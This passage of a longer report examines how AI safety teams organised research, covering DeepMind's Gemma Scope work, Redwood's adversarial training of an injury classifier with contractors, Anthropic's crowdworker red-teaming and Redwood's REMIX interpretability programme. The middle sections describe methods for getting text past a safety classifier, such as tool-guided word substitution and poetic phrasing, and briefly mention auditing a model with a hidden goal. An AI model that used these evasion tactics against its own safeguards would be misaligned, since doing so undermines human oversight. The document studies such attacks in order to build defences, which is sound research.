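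For exploratory work, the team now aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who want to continue without a proxy task should set only one more fixed period. Anthropic's team had a related rule against building much infrastructure for an idea before it had shown some success, and dictionary learning met that standard because it produced features that people could understand. DeepMind's newer rule is stricter because an idea must succeed on a task that makes sense to someone with no interest in features.

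Lindsey's experience is a reason not to apply the rule too strictly. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's assistant character is, and the researchers spent a month or two exploring before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They might have found nothing if they had started with a proxy task. DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

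### A second, larger release

Later that December, the team released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3. It includes autoencoders and transcoders, plus cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first version.

Google DeepMind's team released Gemma Scope 2 although it had lost enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team acknowledges the change in priorities and says it still hopes others will find the tools useful. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, point to a surge of outside work that used autoencoders to study models' behaviour. They were less interested in new autoencoder designs.

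The second release also needed fewer people. It has six authors, and Callum McDougall led most of the project, including the visualizations and automated scoring of features. He could adapt the training code that Lieberum and Varma had designed for the first version. The multi-layer tools were harder to train, so the team saved time by starting them from the finished single-layer ones.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2 to study what further training changes inside a model, a question on the list of open problems for both Gemma Scope releases.

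### The case for discovery

DeepMind's team still thinks autoencoders are good at revealing things that nobody was looking for. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, two of Gemma Scope's early testers, were using autoencoders to study why models invent facts. They found some features that were active only for people or things the model could recall facts about, and others that were active only for those it couldn't. Changing these features made the model invent answers it would otherwise have declined to give, or say it didn't know the answers to easy questions. A linear probe could not have started this project, because someone has to choose what a probe detects and label the examples.

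A commenter on Smith and colleagues' update objected to the test on similar grounds. The researchers had labelled examples of a human concept and compared how well each method found it, a task for which a probe is almost the ideal tool. But the model may use a slightly different concept of harm. An autoencoder that found the model's version could score worse in the comparison and still be more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. The commenter suggested testing instead whether autoencoders help predict when the model will refuse.

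This is a fair criticism of the task, and it doesn't establish how well autoencoders compare with other methods of discovery. DeepMind's team also credits autoencoders with helping researchers find a goal that others had hidden in a model. But the team notes that some of the successful solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search, because the researchers had access to a dataset containing obviously suspicious training documents. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could detect faults in datasets about as well as autoencoders.

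*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal essay, objects more generally that if teams keep only the work that beats simple baselines, they will select for methods that improve a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. DeepMind's team accepts part of this objection. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, but think some of the field should pursue it. They expect too many researchers to choose it anyway, because it is more enjoyable.

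### Would an earlier baseline have helped?

The 2025 comparison used a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. Activations from one place in one layer take up about 100 tebibytes, or 0.5% of what the team stored for Gemma Scope. The team could therefore have run a first version of the test before training autoencoders for every layer. The test probably would not have stopped the project, since the team needed several negative results to change its mind and wanted autoencoders for every layer so it could trace computations from one layer to the next. But it might have led the team to doubt its measure of progress sooner.

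An early test can save a lot of work even if it rarely changes the plan. Suppose two people need two weeks for the test, and eight people would then spend six months scaling the method. The test takes 4 person-weeks and the project 208. If the test has a one in ten chance of correctly stopping the project, it saves about 21 person-weeks of project work on average.

That calculation assumes a good baseline. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers were fooled several times by promising results for autoencoders, which disappeared once they had worked hard to find a strong alternative. An engineer told to run "a baseline" might have stopped at the first weak one, so a research lead probably has to spend time on finding a strong one.

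The large investment in sparse autoencoders does not seem to have made it much harder for DeepMind's team to change direction. Seven of the eight people who published the negative results had also worked on Gemma Scope, so largely the same people built the autoencoders and tested them. Their skills were also useful in other work, and Kramár and McDougall went on to build tools for the DiffusionGemma study. Changing direction might be harder for a team with a separate group of engineers who only train autoencoders, because a negative result would leave that group without work, but one case isn't enough to tell.

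An early comparison can also lead a team to drop a good line of research too soon. Smith and colleagues found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in autoencoders from one that more work could fix, and most new methods perform worse than well-tested ones at first. After a poor result, a lead could keep one or two people on the method and add engineers only once it beats a strong baseline on at least one task that matters.

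## Contractors and crowdworkers directed by small research teams

A research team can get more done by paying people outside the organization to write or label examples. Contractors and crowdworkers (people who take on small paid tasks through a website) are quick to recruit, and the team can stop hiring them when a line of research ends. But they rarely have a say in the experiments and know little of the team's context, so their work depends heavily on the instructions the research leads write.

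Redwood Research, a non-profit that started work on AI safety in 2021, relied on contractors for its first large project. The project missed its goal, and the leads published a frank account of why.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood wanted to train a model that would never make one particular kind of mistake, as practice for future AI systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. It used physical injuries in fiction as a stand-in for the catastrophe. A language model, the generator, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator wrote another.

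According to *Redwood Research's current project*, the first goal was a classifier so good that nobody could find a prompt with a noticeable chance of producing an injury. Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, describes the target as 99.999% reliability.

The leads chose a failure that no program could check for, so people had to read every example and decide whether anyone in it got hurt. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, gave two reasons for the choice in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability* (2022). He expects that researchers will eventually have to deal with goals that nobody can write down formally. An automatic check might also have led the team to rely on methods that need far more checks than people could make.

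In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) defined a sentence as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than a reader would have expected. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. A shared document covered borderline cases, since labelers soon run into questions such as whether a zombie is a living person.

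More than 100 people labeled examples, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. The paper has 12 authors, so the project had about two regular labelers per author.

### The contractors' task

The main method was adversarial training, in which people look for inputs that a model gets wrong and the team trains the model on them. Contractors worked on a web page that showed the classifier's score as they typed. They could submit an example once its score fell below 5%, if they believed it still described an injury.

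In the first round, contractors wrote examples from scratch. The team then had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrase them, and paid people to label the paraphrases that fooled the classifier. This produced data faster because checking for an injury takes much less time than inventing one. In the last round, contractors rewrote existing violent passages with two new tools. One highlighted the words most likely to affect the classifier's score. The other offered plausible replacements for a word, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

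| Source of training examples | Number | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Story passages, selected to include more injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by contractors from scratch | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten by contractors with the tools | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors therefore wrote or rewrote about 6,400 adversarial examples for training. The team also measured how long they took to find one.

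| Classifier under attack | Without the tools | With the tools | Increase in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.5 times |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7 times |

Redwood later rounded this up to a doubling of speed. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but the tools clearly helped. Contractors also found the work much more frustrating without them. A few engineers built the software once, and it made every contractor faster without taking more of the leads' time.

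### What the training achieved

The table also shows that adversarial training made the classifier about twice as hard to fool, at least for these contractors, but did not measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. In a test set of 100,033 passages, labelers found 2,447 injuries. The classifier missed two before adversarial training and two after. Ziegler and colleagues estimated that the filtered system would produce an injury 0.0030% of the time before the training and 0.0022% after, but the margins of error were much larger than the difference.

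Both rates are low because the team set a very strict threshold, and the contractors' adversarial examples contributed little. At that threshold, the system rejected more than half of the sentences the generator proposed. Readers judged the remaining sentences about as good as unfiltered ones.

After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, one of its authors, spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tools to write a passage in which a character dies outright. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below the threshold of about 0.18%. Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team had fallen "well short" of its target and that its first announcement had been too positive.

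### The leads' diagnosis

Most of the contractors' examples were borderline. In a typical one, a remark in conversation implies that someone's throat was cut the day before, but a reader could easily miss it. Ziegler did not blame the contractors, whose instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. The easiest way to do that was to make the injury less obvious.

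The classifier therefore had little training on blatant failures, which mattered most. With ten times as many contractors, Redwood would have had roughly ten times as many borderline examples. Ziegler thought the team should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injury they could get past the classifier.

Contractors also kept using the same few tactics. Surge AI selected contractors with a background in creative writing, some understanding of AI and a lot of patience. It reports that their first simple tricks all failed. Once they found approaches that worked, such as describing an injury in poetic language, they concentrated on variations of those. This was sensible, since the task did not reward new ideas more than repeated ones.

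More people might have helped a little, because different people think of different tricks. When Redwood's own researchers attacked the classifier, they used other approaches and found more blatant failures. But the contractors could keep using the same tactics mainly because the leads retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the final tools. Suppose a tactic stops working after the classifier has trained on 200 examples of it. Contractors who submit 4,000 examples would need about 20 tactics if the team retrained after every 200, but perhaps only two if it retrained once, halfway through. Hiring more contractors would bring in the 4,000 examples sooner without changing the number of tactics needed.

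Infrequent updates may also have made the measured improvement misleading. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize the style of the contractors' examples, such as odd word choices left by the replacement tool, rather than the injuries they described. It would then be harder to fool with the same tools but no safer elsewhere. If the classifier had gone through more rounds of training, contractors would have had to write examples that looked like ordinary stories to fool it.

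The last fault was the choice of task. Redwood cared about future systems capable of deliberately causing a catastrophe, whereas its classifier could fail simply because it did not understand a sentence. A larger model would have understood more and made fewer mistakes, but this would have taught the team little about how to stop a capable system from misbehaving. Ziegler would have preferred to count only vividly described injuries and to train the generator itself to avoid them. A weak model would then rarely fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill.

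He told Filan that the broad definition had also removed any margin of safety, because the team trained and tested the classifier on the same wide range of ambiguous injuries. The team could have trained on that range and counted only clear injuries as failures in the test.

More contractors might have helped with one problem. Even after adversarial training, the classifier rated over 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training as more likely harmless than injurious. In a retrospective, Ziegler attributes this to small models that could not learn much from about 6,000 examples. More examples might have improved the fit, but they would have been just as borderline unless the leads had also changed the instructions.

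### Mistakes that were expensive to undo

Once contractors have labelled a lot of data, changing the design can make much of that data useless. Early on, Redwood trained its generator on only the first part of a story archive sorted by file name, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider made up far too much of the training data. By the time the team noticed, contractors had labelled many sentences from this generator, and Ziegler decided not to start again. The test may therefore have covered a narrower range of injuries than the team intended.

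A misunderstanding with a supplier also left labelers of the test passages without the "Unsure" option that labelers of the training data had. For consistency, Ziegler and colleagues removed the option from the adversarial test set as well, and many borderline examples ended up labeled "Yes". A labeler working alongside the team might have asked about the missing option.

The team also found, after paying for two labels on each of the 100,033 test passages, that simply counting the classifier's misses would not give the system's failure rate. The generator tries again after each rejection, so a violent prompt gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the classifier misses one injury in 1,000 and never rejects a harmless sentence:

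| | Calm prompt | Violent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious sentences among those proposed | 5% | 95% |
| Chance that a proposed sentence is an injury the classifier misses | 0.005% | 0.095% |
| Chance that the classifier accepts a proposed sentence | 95% | 5.1% |
| Chance that the final output is an injury | 0.005% | 1.9% |

The last row is the second row divided by the third. A simple count would make the violent prompt look 19 times as risky as the calm one, when it is about 350 times as risky. The team corrected for this by giving more weight to prompts for which the classifier rarely accepts a sentence. This correction let the team use one set of labels to evaluate four classifiers. Labelling each classifier's output separately would have taken about four times as many labels.

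### Was the failure predictable?

Critics of Redwood argued in 2023 that the result was unsurprising. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers against deliberate attacks. On one standard benchmark, the best classifier was still right less than half the time after barely visible changes to the images. Redwood had let its attackers change anything they liked, which is harder to defend against. The critics thought that reading more and consulting specialists would have saved time and money, and they linked the mistake to Redwood's lack of senior machine learning researchers.

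A researcher who had advised Redwood on its later work replied that almost any ambitious project looks doomed once it has failed, and that people had also advised against many of the researcher's own projects that later succeeded. The researcher thought Redwood had picked a good problem but should have realized much sooner that its methods would not work. Redwood had also taken on two difficulties at once: a kind of failure that only people could recognize, and attackers with no restrictions. The critics then clarified that they did not object to the choice of problem. Another commenter thought image classifiers were the wrong comparison, because Meta and others had already used people to find adversarial examples for text models.

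Redwood next paused its use of contractors and moved to simpler tasks in which a program could recognize a failure, so that it could test ideas faster. According to the adviser, the team made less progress than it wanted over several months and then stopped. Robustness against unrestricted attackers therefore seems to have been hard even without contractors, and better instructions alone might not have saved the original project, though they would have made its failure more informative. Ziegler did not regard the project as a proper negative result, because the team's own choices could explain the outcome.

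### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In the same year, Anthropic used crowdworkers for a task that needed much less precision. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The recruits made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful.

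The instructions were short. Workers chose their own topic and held a conversation of about four turns. At each turn they saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. The team did not define "harmful" and left the judgment to the workers.

Each choice between two answers became training data for a preference model, which learned to score answers by how harmless they were. Anthropic then used the scores to make the assistant safer, either by generating 16 answers and keeping the least harmful or by training the assistant to give answers that score well (reinforcement learning from human feedback). OpenAI also used human comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

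This design could tolerate a lot of uneven work. A failed attack still produced comparisons, and an occasional wrong choice does little damage when a model learns from thousands of comparisons. Redwood had less room for labeling errors because it wanted at most one failure in 100,000. If labelers make one mistake in 1,000, they introduce about 100 errors into 100,000 labels, which could easily hide the single failure the team is looking for.

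Ganguli and colleagues also wanted to learn which assistants were easier to attack, and they did not need to eliminate every failure. They compared four types of assistant in three sizes. Among assistants trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The most protective method was to generate 16 answers and keep the least harmful, which resembles Redwood's filter. It worked partly because the answers it kept were evasive.

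The crowdworkers had some of the same limitations as Redwood's contractors. About 50 of them made about 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template, asking for an insult for one group after another. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, and Anthropic found that they could finish at least two sets an hour. A worker who used a template to finish four sets an hour would have earned $30 to $38 instead of $15 to $19, whether or not the extra conversations were useful.

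The dataset also had gaps. Anthropic's staff informally found a class of successful attacks that was missing from it. No crowdworker tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, which the instructions had not mentioned. The team had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity and was unsure whether it had struck the right balance.

### Pay and working conditions

The work can be unpleasant, since people spend hours writing or reading harmful text. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed specialists in content moderation before starting, warned workers about the material, and let them avoid topics they didn't want to deal with. The people who later reviewed the conversations could preview a text and skip it, and could talk to each other and the researchers in a chat channel. In an optional survey, reviewers mostly reported low levels of negative emotion, though people who disliked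 the work may have been less likely to answer. Pay was at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour, and the Upwork freelancers got $20 an hour.

Redwood could not report what its labelers earned because it had hired them through another company. It put the cost of a 13-minute attack at about $8, or roughly $37 an hour, but it is unclear how much of that the worker received. Futurism describes data labelers as typically overworked and underpaid, with many living in poorer countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. That describes the industry rather than these two projects, but it shows why it matters whether a research team knows what its supplier pays.

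### Checking contracted work

Redwood's labelers first had to label ten passages correctly, as judged against the staff's own answers. Such gold-standard items are cheap because the leads write them once. The chance of passing is the labeler's accuracy multiplied by itself ten times, assuming one attempt and items of equal difficulty:

| Labeler's accuracy | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
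| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A ten-item test screens out people who are guessing, but about a third of people who get one answer in ten wrong on average would still pass. So Redwood also audited some of each labeler's later work.

Another method is to have two people label the same item and send disagreements to a more experienced auditor. Redwood did this for its whole test set, but 89% of its training passages had only one label. In the test set, labelers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial passages and 0.39% of ordinary ones. That 0.39% was 391 passages, in a set with only 2,447 injuries. The best and worst classifiers differed by a single missed injury, so a few wrong decisions by the auditors could have changed their order.

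Anthropic tested agreement on 1,000 of its conversations, each of which three new reviewers rated for success. It used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the five-point scale, the reviewers and the original attacker scored only 0.32. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

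If each reviewer calls 35% of attacks successful, about the share the attackers themselves reported, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers agree on about 80% of attacks. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.35² + 0.65² = 54.5%.

People are also unreliable judges of their own success. Redwood's contractors were supposed to submit only examples they believed were injurious, but labelers found an injury in just 62% of the tool-assisted examples used for training. Counting submissions would therefore have overstated the number of successful examples. Ziegler's retrospective gives the figure as 79% without explaining the difference.

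Two careful workers can agree on a wrong label because the instructions are wrong or because both lack the necessary knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers could tell if an answer about weapons or drugs would really help someone, and suggested bringing in specialist organizations. Expert review can correct such errors, but it takes up the time of people who are hard to find.

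### Paying only for verified successes

Public red-teaming contests and bounties can pay only for attacks that a judge has confirmed. Organizers don't have to select or train participants, and anyone with an unusual idea can try it. Organizers can also pay only for the first use of each tactic, which would have discouraged the repetition that Redwood saw. However, someone has to judge every submission, and participants can submit as many as they like.

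Suppose two reviewers each spend 2 minutes on every submission, and a research lead spends 10 minutes on each one they disagree about. With Anthropic's level of agreement, about 20% of submissions would go to the lead. Clearer rules might reduce this to 2%.

| Submissions | Reviewers' time | Lead's time with 20% in dispute | Lead's time with 2% in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 67 hours | 33 hours | 3 hours |
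| 10,000 | 667 hours | 333 hours | 33 hours |
| 100,000 | 6,667 hours | 3,333 hours | 333 hours |

A lead with 20 hours a week for supervision would need about 17 weeks to settle the disputes from 10,000 submissions under the vague rules, and less than two weeks under the clear ones. Hiring more reviewers would speed up the first round of judging but would not reduce disputes. To reduce them, the lead has to improve the rules, preferably before the contest opens.

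Judging also takes more time per success as models get safer. If 35% of submissions succeed and 20% are disputed and go to the lead, each confirmed success takes about 6 minutes of the lead's time. If only 1% succeed and the share of disputes stays the same, each takes 200 minutes.

Organizers can save most of this time by having a program judge the submissions. Redwood's web page automated half of the judging by accepting an example only if the classifier's score was low enough, but people still had to decide whether the example contained an injury. A contest could automate all of it by asking participants to make a model reveal a particular password, since a program can search the model's output for it. The lead's time would then hardly grow with the number of submissions. But success would show only that a model can leak a password, and the lead would still have to decide whether that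 is a good stand-in for the harm that matters.

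## REMIX, an attempt to run interpretability research in parallel

In late 2021, Redwood split its research between adversarial training, which it had used for the injury classifier, and interpretability. In the winter of 2022–23, it tried to get many more people to do interpretability at once. The Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX, brought junior researchers to Berkeley to work out how a language model produces particular behaviours. Unlike the contractors, REMIX participants had to come up with hypotheses and design experiments themselves.

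### The plan

Redwood Research expected to accept 30 to 50 people, most of them for December, January or both. Applicants needed some Python and linear algebra, but no experience in interpretability. Redwood asked them to stay for at least a month and offered to pay for their time, travel and housing.

In the first week, participants would learn Redwood's software for experimenting on models and use it to repeat some of the staff's earlier results. Then small groups would each choose a model behaviour and try to explain it. Most would study the same model, probably GPT-2 small, an early and fairly weak language model from OpenAI. Redwood also considered setting up a wiki where groups could record what they noticed about each part of the model.

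Some participants would lead teams. They would arrive early to learn the tools, stay for about two months, help the others get started, and give them research advice. Redwood recruited these leaders through the same application form as the other participants, so some of them might have only a few weeks' more experience than the people they advised. Redwood had at most 15 researchers, or 20 with interns. If one lead had spent 20 hours a week supervising 40 participants, each would have received half an hour a week.

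Redwood wanted research results and possible new staff. It also thought that someone might one day need to run a huge collaborative project on AI alignment, and it wanted to practise.

Redwood Research later confirmed that the programme ran but gave no attendance figure, and no other first-hand count was found. Few publications credit the programme. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates part of the search for the components behind a behaviour, acknowledges REMIX's support and thanks Oliver Hayman for an earlier prototype he worked on there. Other groups may have published work without mentioning REMIX. The programme may have contributed more to recruitment than to published research. By spring 2023, ARC Evals, an evaluation group that later became METR, had three employees and two people on trial who had come through Redwood's training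 programmes or hiring rounds, though it did not say how many had attended REMIX.

### A common standard of evidence

Redwood had thought it impractical to spread interpretability research across many people because researchers had no clear standard for judging an explanation. A reviewer had to understand both the behaviour and the proposed explanation in depth, then decide whether to believe it. With a dozen groups, a few senior people would have had to do this for each one.

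Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a method that automates much of the checking. It has three steps:

1. The researcher states which parts of the model matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries.
2. A program runs the model, replacing its activations with activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference. If a part supposedly does not matter, its replacement can come from any input. If it supposedly carries some piece of information, the replacement must come from an input for which that information is the same.
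3. The program measures how well the model still performs. If the hypothesis is right, performance should hardly change.

In an example from Chan and colleagues, a model receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, and the model outputs yes if either is, regardless of the third number. The program may swap A's activation between the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) because both start with a number above 3, but it may not swap B's because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

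The result can be expressed as the share of performance that survives:

score = (scrubbed performance − random performance) / (original performance − random performance)

Random performance is the model's performance when all the activations come from randomly chosen inputs. Suppose the hypothesis above is right, the model always answers correctly, and the first and second numbers are each above 3 half the time, independently of each other. A second researcher claims that only the first number matters.

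| Hypothesis | Correct answers after scrubbing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Either of the first two numbers is enough | 100% | 100% |
| Only the first number matters | 75% | 33% |
| Nothing in the input matters | 62.5% | 0% |

Under the second hypothesis, the program takes B's activation from a random input. The model still correctly outputs yes when the first number is above 3, which happens in half of cases. In the other half, its answer depends on the wrong second number, so it is right only half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 50% + 25% = 75%. In the last row, the model outputs yes 75% of the time regardless of the input, and yes is the right answer 75% of the time, so it is correct in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of cases. The second hypothesis therefore scores (75 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5) = 33%.

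A low score is good evidence against a hypothesis, but a high score does not confirm it. A hypothesis that says only that the answer depends on all three numbers in some way rules nothing out, so the program has nothing to replace and the score is 100%. A researcher can also be wrong about what a part does without changing the score. Suppose A is active when the first number is 3 or less, but the researcher thinks it is active when the number is above 3. The same pairs of inputs count as equivalent either way, so the program makes the same replacements. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

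Redwood Research still expected the method to make reviewing much more efficient, and planned to require it for all serious work that participants submitted for internal review. A reviewer can send back an explanation that scores 20% without studying it, but still has to read one that scores 90%. The group whose explanation failed also has to decide what to try next, which is when inexperienced researchers are most likely to need a lead's help. If most explanations fail, advising these groups may take up the time the leads saved on reviewing.

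### The indirect-object circuit

Participants had one large example to follow. Given the words "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", GPT-2 small predicts "Bob". Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and others at Redwood had studied how the model does this, a task they called indirect object identification. They traced the behaviour to a circuit, a set of components that work together, made up of 26 attention heads. An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. Roughly, the circuit works as follows:

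1. Some heads detect that one name, Alice, appears twice.
2. Others pass this on to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. A last group copies the remaining name, Bob, as the answer.

The team used this account to predict a mistake. If the circuit selects the name that appears only once, repeating that name should cause an error. The researchers added a sentence such as "David had a good day" before "Elizabeth decided to give a bone to". The model then assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. One of the researchers found these examples after about an hour's thought.

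The project also shows that such work takes a lot of judgment. To check whether a head mattered, the team first replaced its activations with their average over similar sentences. Removing the heads that detect repetition this way seemed to have little effect. But every sentence in the average contained a repeated name, so the average preserved the information that some name had appeared twice. Participants who trusted this result would have left out an important part of the circuit. When the team removed the heads that seemed mainly responsible for the answer, other heads changed their behaviour and made up for most of the loss. The researchers did not know why.

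Variengien later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. He measured the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one. A difference of zero means no preference, so the share that survives scrubbing is the scrubbed difference divided by the original.

| Test | Average logit difference | Share of original | Equivalent odds for the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
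| Original model | About 3.7 | 100% | 40 to 1 |
| Only heads outside the circuit scrubbed | 1.85 | 50% | 6 to 1 |
| Only direct connections between the circuit's heads kept | 0.83 | 22% | 2 to 1 |

The first test is fairer because it left the blocks of neurons between the attention heads intact, and the team had never claimed to explain those blocks. Even so, the circuit accounted for only half of the model's preference. The results also varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

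### The leaders lose confidence

*The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, is a conversation about Redwood's history between two of its leading researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt. They recall applying causal scrubbing to a range of explanations that researchers had proposed over the years. Shlegeris calls the resulting numbers "pretty unimpressive" and says they shook the team, which had believed some of these explanations were good. Greenblatt says earlier papers had given the team the impression that researchers understood models better than they did, though he allows that the team may have read those papers carelessly.

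Greenblatt's own unpublished research supported the same conclusion. He wanted to know how models with two to four layers decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He chose this question because it strongly affects how well a model predicts text, not because it looked easy. He tried to split the prediction into the effects of single words, then pairs, then groups of three, and read a lot of web text as he worked. He found many small rules and corrections to those rules, with no simple way to write them down. He now thinks it was a mistake to spend so much of his time on the software needed to calculate the larger combinations.

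Some of this was public before REMIX began. In the announcement, Shlegeris called its approach "streetlight interpretability", after the person who looks for lost keys only where the light is good. Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain, and he suspected that "is" and "was" were more typical of what models do. He thought the research would probably be worthwhile, but saw strong reasons for scepticism because large groups rarely make progress this way. Redwood went ahead partly to train people and gain experience with big projects.

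According to Greenblatt, the team had already become much more pessimistic before the programme started. Shlegeris grew more pessimistic while it was running. During a week's break in December 2022, he questioned whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much of Redwood's effort. The team then looked for safety problems that nobody could solve without studying a model's internals. Even for those, the best first project usually did not need the kind of explanation REMIX participants were trying to produce.

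Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, and Greenblatt finds that view reasonable. They would rather have spent the time on what AI safety plans should look like when companies are moving fast and resources are short. If Redwood was going to study models' internals, Shlegeris thinks it should have run many simple experiments and reported what it saw, like a biologist with the first microscope, rather than trying to develop one general method. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to the team not being very good at research, especially at knowing when to give up on an approach and how to get a first simple version working. But he also wonders whether Redwood has since become too cautious about ambitious projects.

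Two people who had left the field for other work recorded this retrospective more than two years after the events. The announcement supports their account of early doubts, but they do not list the scores that changed their minds. They discuss REMIX mainly as the period when they lost confidence, and say little about what the participants found.

### The critics and Redwood's replies

The anonymous critics who had called the injury classifier's failure predictable also discussed REMIX in their 2023 assessment of Redwood. They argued that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, gave REMIX projects too little mentoring, and expanded before it had tested its research agenda.

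| | Critics' figures, spring 2023 |
|---|---|
| Funding received since 2021 | Just over $21 million |
| Share for Redwood's own work | About $14 million (the rest paid for a shared office) |
| Researchers at the peak | 15, or 20 with interns |
| Researchers in spring 2023 | 10, including people on trial |
| Staff who had left | About 10 |
| Most experienced machine learning researcher | Four years at OpenAI before joining |

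Redwood had started its first project with about six people. The critics estimated that 25–30% of its spending went to expanding projects such as REMIX before Redwood had an agenda it was confident in. If Redwood had spent all of the $14 million, that would be $3.5 million to $4.2 million. They also noted that Redwood planned to drop this line of research within about six months, which made it hard to justify training dozens of people in it. They based the complaint about mentoring on private conversations and did not say which projects had failed or how much help each group had received.

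Redwood's chief executive agreed with much of this. He called growing too quickly the organization's most important mistake and said it had strained inexperienced managers. Two people at Redwood's main funder had warned him about it several times. He had worried that waiting for a clearer agenda would slow learning and deny people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. He expected a smaller staff to get better management. However, he considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant result, well ahead of the indirect-object study the critics preferred.

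Others disputed the complaint about seniority. One of Redwood's outside advisers rated Shlegeris as highly as a research scientist at a top university. The adviser thought he was stronger on concepts than most people with doctorates in machine learning but weaker on experiments, and would do best alongside a good experimentalist. Another commenter noted that senior researchers are scarce throughout AI safety, so advising Redwood to hire some was not very useful. That is a fair point, but Redwood could still have run a smaller programme. With 12 participants instead of 40, the same 20 hours of weekly supervision would have come to an hour and 40 minutes each.

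### Poor division of labour or poor choice of direction?

REMIX may have disappointed because Redwood had too many beginners per experienced researcher. Or the research direction may have been poor, in which case even well-supervised groups would have produced explanations of little value.

The leaders' account mostly supports the second explanation. Work by Redwood's own staff was already lowering their confidence before most participants arrived. Wang, Conmy, Variengien and their colleagues had far more time than someone visiting for a month, and their circuit still explained only half of the behaviour. Greenblatt worked on "is" and "was" for much longer than any REMIX group could have, and more mentoring would not have made the models simpler.

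This does not show that the division of labour was sound. If Greenblatt is right that the staff were poor at directing research, they probably also directed participants poorly, which would have hurt both the small projects and the large one. The small number of publications is consistent with both explanations. Badly supervised groups would have published little, but so would good groups whose hosts had stopped believing in the work and had little reason to help them write it up.

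The indirect-object study suggests that some of this research needs little of a lead's time. Shlegeris says his part was to tell the researchers to find the biggest circuit they could. But they had more than a month and worked close to people who knew the tools, so they could pick up shared context that REMIX participants lacked.

Redwood could have tested the division of labour by giving the same few behaviours to REMIX groups and to pairs of its own researchers, then comparing their scrubbing scores after a month. Scores of 80% for the staff and 30% for the groups would have meant that supervision was probably the main problem, whereas scores of around 50% for both would have meant it probably wasn't. Redwood already had the scoring method, so the test would mainly have required a month of a few researchers' time.

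## The UK AI Security Institute and shared evaluation software

The groups at REMIX shared a program for checking explanations, but each had to work out what to try next. Evaluations involve more routine work, because almost every test needs the same few steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organization that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, has put those steps into software called Inspect. A new engineer can use it to build a test without writing the code that runs it. AISI gives the software away, so many other evaluators now depend on it too.

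### Staff, money and teams

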